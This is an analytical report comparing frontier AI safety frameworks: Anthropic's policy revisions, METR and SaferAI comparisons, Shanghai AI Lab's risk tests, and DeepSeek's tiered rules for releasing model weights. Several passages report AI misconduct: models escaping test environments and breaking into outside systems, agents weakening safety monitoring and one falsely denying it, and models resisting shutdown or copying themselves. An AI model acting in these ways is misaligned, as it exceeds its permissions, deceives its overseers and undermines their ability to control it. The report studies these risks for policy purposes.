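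So a judgement about research speed can determine whether anyone outside Anthropic must check what it writes about weapons. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress, which Anthropic says has not happened. Mowshowitz rejects the company's conclusion for Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The two measures may not be the same, since researchers can work twice as fast without doubling the models' rate of progress. Still, 1.9 is close enough to 2 that a small change in definition could determine whether the threshold has been crossed.

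### How far American frameworks differ

Anthropic's publications alone would give a flattering picture of American practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve developers as of December 2025, none of them Chinese. Nine are American, if one counts Google DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London. The others are Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada.

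METR looks for nine elements in a safety framework, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, and conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft include all nine. Amazon's has eight, lacking only conditions for halting development. Magic's has seven, xAI's has six, and Nvidia's has five and lacks capability thresholds.

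The table applies the five questions to five of these companies. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from METR's December 2025 comparison, and OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, so anyone quoting one of these four frameworks should first look for a newer version.

| Developer | Whom it binds | What triggers action | What follows | Evidence promised | Outside check |
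|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic: public models and some internal ones | A described ability, judged from tests and argument | Keep or strengthen protections; a required delay only in some situations involving competitors | System cards; risk reports every three to six months | Review of risk reports in narrow cases; a check on procedures about once a year |
| OpenAI, version 2 | OpenAI: models for release, and models in development at "Critical" | "High" or "Critical" ability | No release at "High" without sufficient safeguards; safeguards during development at "Critical" | Findings with each frontier release | None in the release rule; embedded assessors under separate agreements |
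| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Google DeepMind: frontier models and systems | "Critical Capability Levels" | Mitigations, with conditions for halting release and development | Tests that draw out full ability, at stated times | General accountability terms |
| Meta | Meta: frontier AI | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Stop development if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk | Tests that draw out full ability, at stated times | General accountability terms |
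| xAI | xAI: its AI models | Numerical thresholds that xAI "may utilize" | Conditions for halting release, but not development | Neither of those promises about testing | General accountability terms |

METR's definition of accountability terms covers oversight by a company's own board as well as by outsiders, so the last column may make three of the firms look more open to outside inspection than they are.

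The frameworks also differ in which dangers they cover. Google DeepMind's framework and DeepSeek's policy include harmful manipulation, but the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta do not. A company may still test for a danger that its framework omits. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, for example, reports a result against a threshold for harmful manipulation, though the company calls it inconclusive. Meta's framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A Chinese company that copied Meta's list could truthfully say that it was following American practice, but it would have no threshold for loss of control.

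Even when firms cover the same danger, they measure it against different baselines. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Meta's word "uniquely" is looser, because a model that offers the same dangerous help as a rival's might not count as uniquely enabling anything. If every company reasoned that way, each could justify a new model by pointing to a rival's existing one.

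*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. It gives a quotation and reasons for each of the 780 scores. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall is in practices that at least one competitor already promises. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practices scored 75%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

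These scores measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not keep them. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The benchmark is strict for an industry that has been writing such policies only since 2023. The scores are more useful for comparing American companies with each other than for judging whether any of them is safe. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that the company has since replaced.

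### Reading a revision

Anthropic (2026) keeps the old versions of its policy on one web page and gives a reason for each change. Most of the recent versions come with a redline, a copy that marks every alteration, but the page lists none for version 3.0, of 24 February 2026. Anthropic calls that version "a comprehensive rewrite", so a marked copy might well have been unreadable. Without one, however, readers must make the most important comparison themselves.

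| Subject | Version 2, in force until February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model past a threshold | Anthropic may deploy or even store it only with the required safeguards | Anthropic keeps its own protections; the stricter standard is a recommendation to the industry |
| Form of the safeguards | Specific lists of controls for each "AI Safety Level" | For future models, a strong argument that the risk is low |
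| Lower weapons threshold | Helps people with basic training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological weapons only, with serious potential for catastrophe |
| Higher weapons threshold | Substantially helps state programmes with moderate resources | Replaces scarce specialists for a well-resourced team |
| Published reasoning | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full risk reports, redacted, and a public list of safety goals |

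The first row covers the weakened promise. Anthropic's summary of version 2.0 described a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", which did not depend on what anyone else did. Now Anthropic must delay a model in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards.

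The second situation gives foreign developers some influence over Anthropic's obligations. If DeepSeek were about to build a model of that class and published nothing convincing about its safety, this clause would not require Anthropic to wait. Good safety documents from DeepSeek could, at least on paper, help to hold Anthropic to a delay.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also found fixed lists of controls too rigid for models whose abilities nobody can predict in detail.

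The obvious objection is that any company can make this argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. A critic could also point out that Anthropic dropped the stricter rule just as it was about to become burdensome. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed an older threshold for automating research, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". However, the same difficulty also supports Anthropic's claim that the old thresholds no longer worked.

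Some of Anthropic's promises still hold whatever competitors do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists the ASL-3 protections at both weapons thresholds and the duty to describe what the models can do and how the company monitors them. Anthropic must also get approval from its board and the Trust if it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. On balance, the rewrite gives a foreign government more to read but makes it harder to predict when Anthropic would stop.

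Changes of wording inside a threshold are easier to miss. The lower weapons threshold is narrower because it no longer includes nuclear and radiological weapons. The higher one is broader in one way and narrower in another. It now covers private teams as well as states, but a model can no longer qualify by "substantially accelerating existing processes". Anthropic now asks whether the model can replace a specialist. The estimate that people without Mythos 5.2 would need 15 working days to match the work done in a 16-hour exercise would have been more relevant under the old wording.

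Anthropic last reworded that threshold on 26 May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later, on 9 June, it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The timing gives readers good reason to assess the newer models against both wordings, though it doesn't show that the company changed the threshold to suit them.

Loosening a rule is sometimes a fair response to experience. When Anthropic revised its rules in October 2024, it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the short deadline had led to rushed testing. The change weakened a promise, but Anthropic disclosed both the lapse and its reason for the change, and readers can't ask much more of a company that revises its own rules.

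### Incidents and outside evaluators

Developers make some of their most useful disclosures between system cards. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Nine days after OpenAI's report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which a Claude model got onto the internet during a test and broke into the real systems of an outside organisation.

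Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September. It had told the models that they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment.

In its 1 September system card, Anthropic raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and gives the incidents in these reports as the reason. Someone who read only the card would see a one-word change in the rating and might not guess how much had led to it.

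OpenAI has published a longer series. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so the total can't serve as an accident rate. On 20 October, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, an admission that is more informative than most test scores.

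Outside evaluators could in principle correct for such selection, but how much they can do depends on the terms they work under. METR (2026) states its terms at the top of its summary on Claude Opus 5.5. It worked without pay and could send requests to the model over ten business days. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR evaluated whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research. It did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, so its evaluation is not evidence for the verdict on biological weapons.

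In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors also publish independently, each within an agreed scope, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If one of them publishes nothing in the weeks after a release, an analyst in Beijing can't tell whether it found nothing or is still waiting to publish.

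## Reading the Shanghai AI Lab framework and its risk reports

CAICT's January 2026 report used OpenAI's policy as its example of a company policy on frontier risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had already published a detailed Chinese text on such risks, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2025, but no AI company had written it. The laboratory has since published two rounds of tests, covering 31 models, 14 of them American.

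### A laboratory and a consultancy

Concordia AI lists the Shanghai AI Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室) among the "state-backed labs" that helped found the China AI Safety and Development Association. When the state revised its own safety framework in 2025, China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in governance logic. But the laboratory isn't a regulator and can't license a model or fine a company. It also trains its own models, the Intern series, none of which is among the 31 it tested.

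Concordia AI is harder to classify because it does research, hosts conferences, advises on policy, monitors risks and works as a consultant. Brian Tse is its founder and chief executive, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site. In July 2025 it held a forum at the World AI Conference, which Concordia AI describes as having "strong political backing". It also takes commissions from developers. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek paid for its November 2026 test, agreed the fee in advance and had no veto over the findings.

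One organisation helped to write the framework, tested a model for a company that refers to the framework, and publishes an English-language newsletter on Chinese AI safety. This overlap is unsurprising in a field with few specialists, but an analyst who finds the same claim in the framework, the test results and the newsletter may be relying on a single source.

Both organisations have close ties to Western researchers. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report on AI safety research (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), lists Tse and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Zhou Bowen as members of the steering committee. Other members include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Frontier Model Forum's Chris Meserole, all serving as individuals. These ties probably help explain why so much of the framework's vocabulary will be familiar to an American.

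### Whom the framework binds

Shanghai AI Lab can only recommend its framework to developers, whereas Anthropic's management can order its own staff to follow the company's policy. The lab has some freedom as a result, because it loses no sales if it sets a limit too strictly. But it also never had to decide what to do with a finished product that exceeded a limit.

The Chinese state has a separate framework, which isn't law either. Wen Yuheng (文禹衡), a legal scholar, told 央视新闻 in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television programme, that it is not compulsory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, guided the project. That backing gives companies good reason to follow the state framework, whereas the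 Shanghai framework has no regulator behind it.

The names are easy to confuse, and "version 2.0" can mean three different things.

| Name | Publisher | Versions | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | 1.0 (July 2025), 2.0 (2026) | A method for setting risk limits |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 1.0 (July 2025), 1.5 (February 2026) | Two reports of test results |
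| Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform | Concordia AI | 2.0 (July 2026) | A website that tracks test results |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260, a national standards committee | 1.0 (2024), 2.0 (2025), 3.0 (September 2026) | State guidance on AI in general |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the state framework, covers far more than severe risks. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its use, and secondary effects. But one of its five principles is to prevent loss of control, which the Shanghai framework also covers. The state framework also warns in its preface that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control how fast it advances.

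DeepSeek's December 2026 policy refers to version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. In April 2026, the version history on the laboratory's project page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, did not list it, so it probably came out later. Version 2.0 may have been among five research results released at a Shanghai forum on 19 July. *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (王 and 高, 2026) reports that the results included rules for grading risks, but does not name the documents.

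A public list of what changed between versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework is hard to find, whereas Anthropic publishes one for its own policy. The July 2025 tests apply version 1.0, and the lines described below may have changed in 2.0. A reader who wants to know what DeepSeek took from the framework therefore needs the text of 2.0.

### From a scenario to a zone

Version 1.0 begins with an analysis of how harm could come about. The laboratory calls it E-T-C, after its three parts:

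1. Deployment environment: where the model runs and what it can reach. A chatbot in a browser has fewer ways to do damage than an agent with access to a hospital's network.
2. Threat source: who or what would cause the harm.
3. Enabling capability: what the model would have to be able to do.

AI45Lab names a threat source for each of four kinds of risk. Misuse comes from a malicious outsider, loss of control from the model's own tendency to undermine control, accidents from human error or a model's misjudgement, and systemic risks from a poor fit between the technology and existing institutions.

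Readers comparing DeepSeek's policy with the Shanghai framework it refers to could therefore misunderstand the word "systemic." DeepSeek uses it for all the severe risks it covers, including cyberattacks and weapons. The Shanghai framework classifies those two as misuse risks and makes "systemic" a separate category.

The analysis leads to two kinds of line. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could contribute to that outcome, and serves as an early warning. The two lines divide models into three zones, and Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives the action for each:

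- green: routine deployment, with continuous monitoring;
- yellow: stronger mitigations and controlled deployment;
- red: suspension of "development and/or deployment" until the developer has reduced the risk enough.

Because of the words "and/or", a developer could keep a red-zone model off the market but continue training it, and still claim to have followed the framework. The Seoul commitments don't allow this.

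The idea of a yellow line is older than the framework. *Towards AI-45° Law* (December 2024) proposes it as a way to "complement and extend" policies such as Anthropic's, which Anthropic has since rewritten. Models below the line would need only basic tests, while those above it would need stricter assurance. The "45°" refers to the diagonal on a graph of safety against capability, where the two grow at the same pace. According to the paper, scientists would first have to agree on where the lines belong.

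For Chinese developers, the yellow zone may be more awkward than the red one, because "controlled deployment" is hardly possible once the weights are public. A company that took the rule literally would have to test each model before release and, if it fell in the yellow zone, either keep the weights private or find protections that can be built into the weights and still work after release.

### The tests of July 2025

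The Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the framework to 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Nine were American: four versions of Meta's Llama, two of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini. Eight were Chinese, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba, and one came from the French company Mistral. All five closed models were American. The laboratory ran some of the tests with Inspect AI, a free tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, so people outside China can repeat them more easily.

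The results cover seven areas. The last column gives the laboratory's overall mark for each test on a six-point scale, where two is green, four is yellow and six is red.

| Area | What the models had to do | Zone | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Break into servers to find a hidden "flag"; carry out an attack alone | No model crossed the yellow line | 2 for each test |
| Biological and chemical risks | Find errors in laboratory protocols; answer or refuse hazardous questions | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models | 2 for protocols; 3 for each kind of hazardous question |
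| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most in yellow | 3 |
| Strategic deception | Stay honest under pressure; show full ability when tested | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow | 2 for honesty; 3 for hiding ability |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursue the stated goal, with no hidden one | No model crossed the yellow line | 1 |
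| Self-replication | Copy itself to other machines without supervision | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow | 4 |
| Collusion | Commit fraud together with other agents | None assigned | None |

Self-replication has the worst mark even though most models were in the green zone. The mark presumably reflects the reasoning models that did worst, which is sensible because one dangerous model is enough to cause harm. But the mark and the phrase "most models" give quite different impressions of the same result.

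"Most models" is a weak measure because the sample ranged from tiny models to some of the strongest of the time. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the smallest Llama scored 4.9, DeepSeek's R1 scored 50.3 and o4-mini scored 61.2. Weak models are likely to land in green because they can't do much, so adding more of them would make the overall picture look safer.

The weapons results also need careful reading, because the tests of hazardous knowledge measured both what a model knew and whether it refused to answer. Anthropic runs many of its own weapons tests on versions of Claude without refusal training, which outside laboratories can't normally obtain. A good result in Shanghai could therefore mean either that a model lacked dangerous knowledge or that it refused to share it. Refusal is a less durable safeguard in an open-weight model, because users can alter the weights to remove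 it.

Similar labels also refer to different things in the two countries. Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns how much a model speeds up the work. The Shanghai test with a similar name examined whether a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. A model could pass or fail the Shanghai test whether it doubled the pace of research or was no use as a researcher.

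No model crossed a red line, but newer models tended to have lower safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion, even where every model was still in the green zone. This decline is less prominent than the red-line finding but at least as important.

Under the framework's rule, models in the yellow zone for persuasion should be deployed only with controls. Thirteen of the 18 were open-weight models already in circulation, so it was too late to control them. The laboratory calls its boundaries preliminary, and it may be fairest to treat this result the same way. The yellow threshold for persuasion may also be too low to guide real decisions.

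### Version 1.5, February 2026

The second report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), updates five of the seven areas but has no new tests of biological and chemical risks or of collusion. The lack of biological and chemical tests is the more serious omission. American system cards devote much of their space to biological weapons, while this Chinese series has no results on biological or chemical risks for any model released after July 2025.

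Eight of the 13 new models are Chinese, from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba. The five American ones are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Google's open-weight Gemma 3. The list has no DeepSeek model, but the accompanying text still names DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral among the models selected, apparently because the laboratory reused a sentence from the first report. Anyone who searched the document for "DeepSeek" could easily conclude that the laboratory had tested DeepSeek's latest model.

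The tests provide some public evidence about models from Zhipu and MiniMax, neither of which appears to have published the framework it promised under the Seoul commitments.

Liu and colleagues report these findings:

- On cyberattacks, models solved tasks of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering.
- On persuasion, recent reasoning models were considerably better than earlier ones at changing the opinions of other models. A training method the team devised cut the shift in opinion by up to 62.36%.
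- On deception, training data in which only 1–5% of the examples were flawed was enough to make a model dishonest in unrelated subjects.
- On uncontrolled AI research, agents picked up unsafe habits as they added to their own memories and tools. Safety reminders gave only "superficial protection".
- On self-replication, a new test examined whether models would copy themselves when someone kept threatening to shut them down.

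The team observed agents running on OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act on a user's behalf, as they took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The interaction did not appear to make the agents less safe, which is mildly reassuring.

Version 1.5 gives more attention to defences than its predecessor, but its abstract and introduction assign no zones. They report that models have become more persuasive, but not whether the laboratory would now move any area from green to yellow. This is a loss, because the zones connect test results to decisions about release.

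### Cyberattacks, from scenario to zone

In a cyberattack, for example, the threat source is an outsider who wants to break into a system, and the environment is one in which the model can use hacking tools and reach other computers. Liu and colleagues distinguish between cases where the model could help a person who lacks the skill to attack alone, which researchers call uplift, and cases where it could carry out the attack itself.

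In the uplift test, the model worked through capture-the-flag exercises in a sealed environment with standard hacking software. It had to get into a server and find a particular piece of text, and it scored points for each one it found. For autonomous attacks, version 1.5 uses 32 simulated environments, with 17 new and more complex scenarios. The model has to find a weakness and build an exploit for it without a person's help.

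In July 2025 both tests received a mark of two, which is green and calls for routine deployment with monitoring. The February results help explain why the laboratory might have been relaxed about the danger at the time. Agents often succeeded at the first attempt or not at all. When something went wrong, they rarely found the mistake or changed their approach, though real attackers spend much of their time doing both.

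The last step, converting points to a zone, takes judgement. Counting flags in an exercise is much easier than measuring the harm from an attack on a hospital, and there is no established number of flags that should count as an early warning. American developers have the same difficulty, as Anthropic's reasoning on new biological weapons shows.

Green ratings also go out of date quickly. The 2025 rating covers models that few people still use. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face only a year after the first report. In August 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

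### The yellow line and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

An American capability threshold is closer to a yellow line than to a red one, because a model that reaches it will, in METR's words, "require new mitigations". For example, OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which Astra met, did not automatically require the company to stop.

The two texts describe a similar ability. The Shanghai test requires a model to analyze a weakness and develop a working exploit on its own. OpenAI requires this too, but specifies that the flaws must be unknown and that the model must be able to find them in many well-protected systems. The Shanghai definition doesn't include these conditions, so, read literally, it might cover a model that exploited a known flaw in a badly maintained server.

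That makes sense if the yellow line is an early warning, but it rules out a direct comparison. A model in Shanghai's yellow zone could be well short of "Critical". A model that reached "Critical" would almost certainly have the ability described in the Shanghai test, but whether it had also crossed the red line would depend on the harm it could cause in a particular setting.

Translators should be especially careful with 红线, "red line". Chinese readers who see it used for an American capability threshold may think that OpenAI released a model after crossing a limit it had promised to respect. CAICT complicates this further by using 红线 largely for legal compliance. Translators should translate "capability threshold" literally and, ideally, add a note on what the company must do when a model reaches it.

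### Researchers' views and companies' conduct

The framework and risk reports show what Chinese researchers think, but they show very little about what most Chinese companies do. The laboratory chose the models itself and tested what was already available, so a result for Kimi or Qwen isn't evidence that Moonshot or Alibaba ran a similar test. The reports also don't show that any developer held back a model because of a yellow rating.

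The laboratory's side makes only a modest claim of influence. Zhou Bowen's page at Tsinghua University lists the first report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and describes it as "Adopted by international AI safety institutions". The page doesn't name the institutions or any company, or explain what adopting a report involves.

DeepSeek is the important exception, because its policy refers to version 2.0. A leading developer thus took the framework seriously enough to use it in its own rules within about a year and a half of the first version. The two texts still differ. According to 刘, who does not mention the Shanghai framework, DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis for its stronger models but sorts them into tiers by comparing them with other developers' models. Version 1.0 of the Shanghai framework starts from a scenario of harm, so a model's rating would not improve merely because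 a rival released a more dangerous one.

An American official can reasonably cite the framework as evidence that state-backed researchers in China regard some risks as grounds for halting a model. To say the same of Alibaba or Moonshot, the official would need a document in which the company itself promises to halt a model over such risks.

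## Reading a Chinese company's framework: DeepSeek, December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page document titled *DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要* ("Summary of DeepSeek's AI Systemic Risk Management Policy") in the transparency section of its website. In it, the company promises not to release a model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. The Seoul commitments contain such a promise, but DeepSeek did not sign them, and the Chinese industry commitments do not contain one.

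赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, an article for the Beijing News, that the 12 pages are the public summary (摘要) of an internal framework. A rule missing from the summary may still exist inside the company, but nobody outside can hold DeepSeek to it.

### What DeepSeek tests, and in which form

DeepSeek has a broad definition of loss of control, one of the policy's four risk areas. Its examples include models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, resist changes to their goals, seek power, or build other AI systems without supervision. Anthropic has a separate threshold for the automation of AI research, while DeepSeek includes it under loss of control, along with resisting shutdown. Concordia AI had seen a DeepSeek model resist shutdown in tests published a week earlier.

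In each area, DeepSeek's testers have to answer three questions: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. As 刘 points out, a model that can deceive people differs from one that also tends to. This distinction is most useful for loss of control and less reassuring for weapons, where the intent to cause harm comes from a malicious user.

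DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately, and approval for the website and API does not extend to the weights. Before it publishes any weights, DeepSeek will retest the model in all four areas with the guardrails on its servers switched off.

This test is sensible but milder than it may sound, because it removes the filters around the model but leaves in place any refusals DeepSeek has trained into it. Anthropic's weapons tests on versions of Claude without refusal training are closer to testing what a determined attacker could turn an open-weight model into. An American who reads "tested without guardrails" in a DeepSeek model card should check whether the testers also removed the refusals.

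DeepSeek can apply only limited safeguards to published weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the fullest press account of the policy, lists careful filtering of training data, safety training, a model card, and licence terms that cover the four kinds of harm. After release, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about the model and take complaints through a published contact. Licence terms do little to stop someone already planning a crime. They may also be hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's usual practice, since ChinaTechNews reports that it releases weights mainly under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

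### The three tiers

DeepSeek places each model it is considering releasing in one of three tiers, called L1, L2 and L3. It chooses the tier by comparing the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading closed models available through an API.

| Tier | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
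| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis; strict mitigations, preferably ones that still work after release; a test without guardrails; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | No release unless a red-line analysis shows a recorded safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

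DeepSeek assigns the tier separately for each area and ignores the model's overall ranking. A model that is mediocre at most things could still be among the best at writing malware, and its overall ranking would not show that.

A red-line analysis assesses how far the model's remaining risk is from a level that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company refers to version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework for the kinds of red line. The tiers contain no red lines. A model in L3 has caught up with the best models in the world in some dangerous area, but it has not necessarily crossed a red line.

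English reports make the L3 rule sound a little stricter than it is. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* both describe the safety margin as "sufficient". The clause, as 程 reproduces it, requires the margin to be "internally recorded" (经内部记录的) but does not specify its size. 程 also explains the margin as enough distance from the red line, which is surely the intention. But a foreign official quoting the rule against DeepSeek could insist only that the company have a margin and record it internally.

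The Chinese accounts also differ on how DeepSeek defines an L1 model. 程 writes that its *risk* is lower than that of the strongest open-weight model, while 刘 writes that its *ability* is lower. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests might move it to a lower tier if DeepSeek compares risks, but can't if it compares abilities.

### An invented example

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a model called X and gives it a score out of 100 for dangerous ability in each area. The model and the numbers are invented. DeepSeek has published no such scale and relies on expert judgement instead.

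| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Best closed model | X | Tier of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 85 | 68 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 75 | 41 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 70 | 48 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 65 | 30 | L1 |

DeepSeek could approve X for its website first, with filters that block requests for working exploits. Releasing the weights needs a separate decision, for which the testers switch off the filters and run the tests again. X passes the ordinary assessment in the three areas where it is L1.

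DeepSeek has more to do for cyberattacks. It has to set out how X might contribute to an unacceptable outcome, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital network, and how close X comes to making one possible. It then has to choose mitigations. The filters on its servers don't help here, so it might remove exploit code from the training data and retrain X. It also has to consider a staged release, though it may decide against one. For instance, it could give the weights to security firms a month early so that they can use X to find and repair flaws.

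Finally, the ethics committee approves or refuses the release. Its decision covers the whole model, because nobody can publish the weights for biology and persuasion while withholding those for hacking. So one L2 area is enough to send X to the committee. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

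If X had scored 88 on cyberattacks, it would have been L3. The filters would still protect the hosted service, but DeepSeek could publish the weights only if the analysis showed a margin below the red line.

### When rivals improve

Now suppose the committee refuses, and X stays on DeepSeek's servers. Four months later, another company publishes the weights of a model that scores 72 on cyberattacks. X has not changed and still scores 68, but it is now below the strongest open-weight model, so it falls to L1 in every area. DeepSeek would no longer need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval to publish X.

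The same thing can happen at the top. A model that scores 88 is L3 while the best closed model scores 85. If an American company then releases a closed model that scores 95, the first model becomes L2 and no longer needs a safety margin. The L3 rule may therefore delay the release of a dangerous model's weights without preventing it.

The boundary between L1 and L2 can only move up. Nobody can recall published weights, so the strongest open-weight model available next year will be at least as strong as this year's. The boundary between L2 and L3 could in principle move down, since a company can withdraw a closed model.

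There are good reasons to compare models like this. If a criminal can already download a better model, releasing a weaker one adds little danger. Comparing two models is also easier than measuring how dangerous one is, since developers can run the same test on both even if nobody knows which score is dangerous. And a delay helps if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

However, the argument depends on the two models being real substitutes. X might run on a cheap computer while its stronger rival needs a data centre, or X might be better at the one step that most attackers find hard, and a single score would not reflect either difference. More importantly, the tier depends on the least careful company in the market. If a developer anywhere in the world publishes a dangerous model without testing it, DeepSeek's requirements for its own models immediately become lighter.

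DeepSeek seems to have thought about part of this problem. When its staff estimate a risk, they must record how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, what the model adds to existing dangers, and what it contributes cumulatively. Staff could use the cumulative entry to object that ten releases, each of which adds little, can add a lot together. L1 models must still pass a safety assessment, and DeepSeek promises not to proceed when the remaining risk is unacceptable, regardless of what rivals have done. However, L1 models do not receive the closer scrutiny that might reveal the risk.

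To apply the tiers, DeepSeek must also know how capable the closed models are. If it tests them through their public services, the models' guardrails will block many of the questions and lower their scores. That would make L3 easier to reach, so the error would be on the side of caution. DeepSeek could instead rely on results that American developers publish in their system cards, in which case an American company's disclosures could help determine whether a Chinese company releases its weights.

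### Fixed thresholds and American exceptions

Most American thresholds are fixed descriptions of an ability. A model that meets Anthropic's description of CB-1 reaches that threshold no matter how many other models also meet it. Under such a rule, X would keep its classification until someone changed X or the rule.

American companies do allow for their rivals, but in other places. Meta's "uniquely enable" test can work much like DeepSeek's L1, and Anthropic's duty to delay a model depends partly on its competitors. OpenAI has the most explicit clause. When it revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk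 of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Critics can fairly say that both companies let the least careful developer influence their standards. But OpenAI has to decide on a change and announce it, so outsiders can object. At DeepSeek, the requirement changes as soon as the comparison does, so there is no decision to announce. DeepSeek could remove much of this difference by publishing a short notice whenever a held-back model moves to a lower tier.

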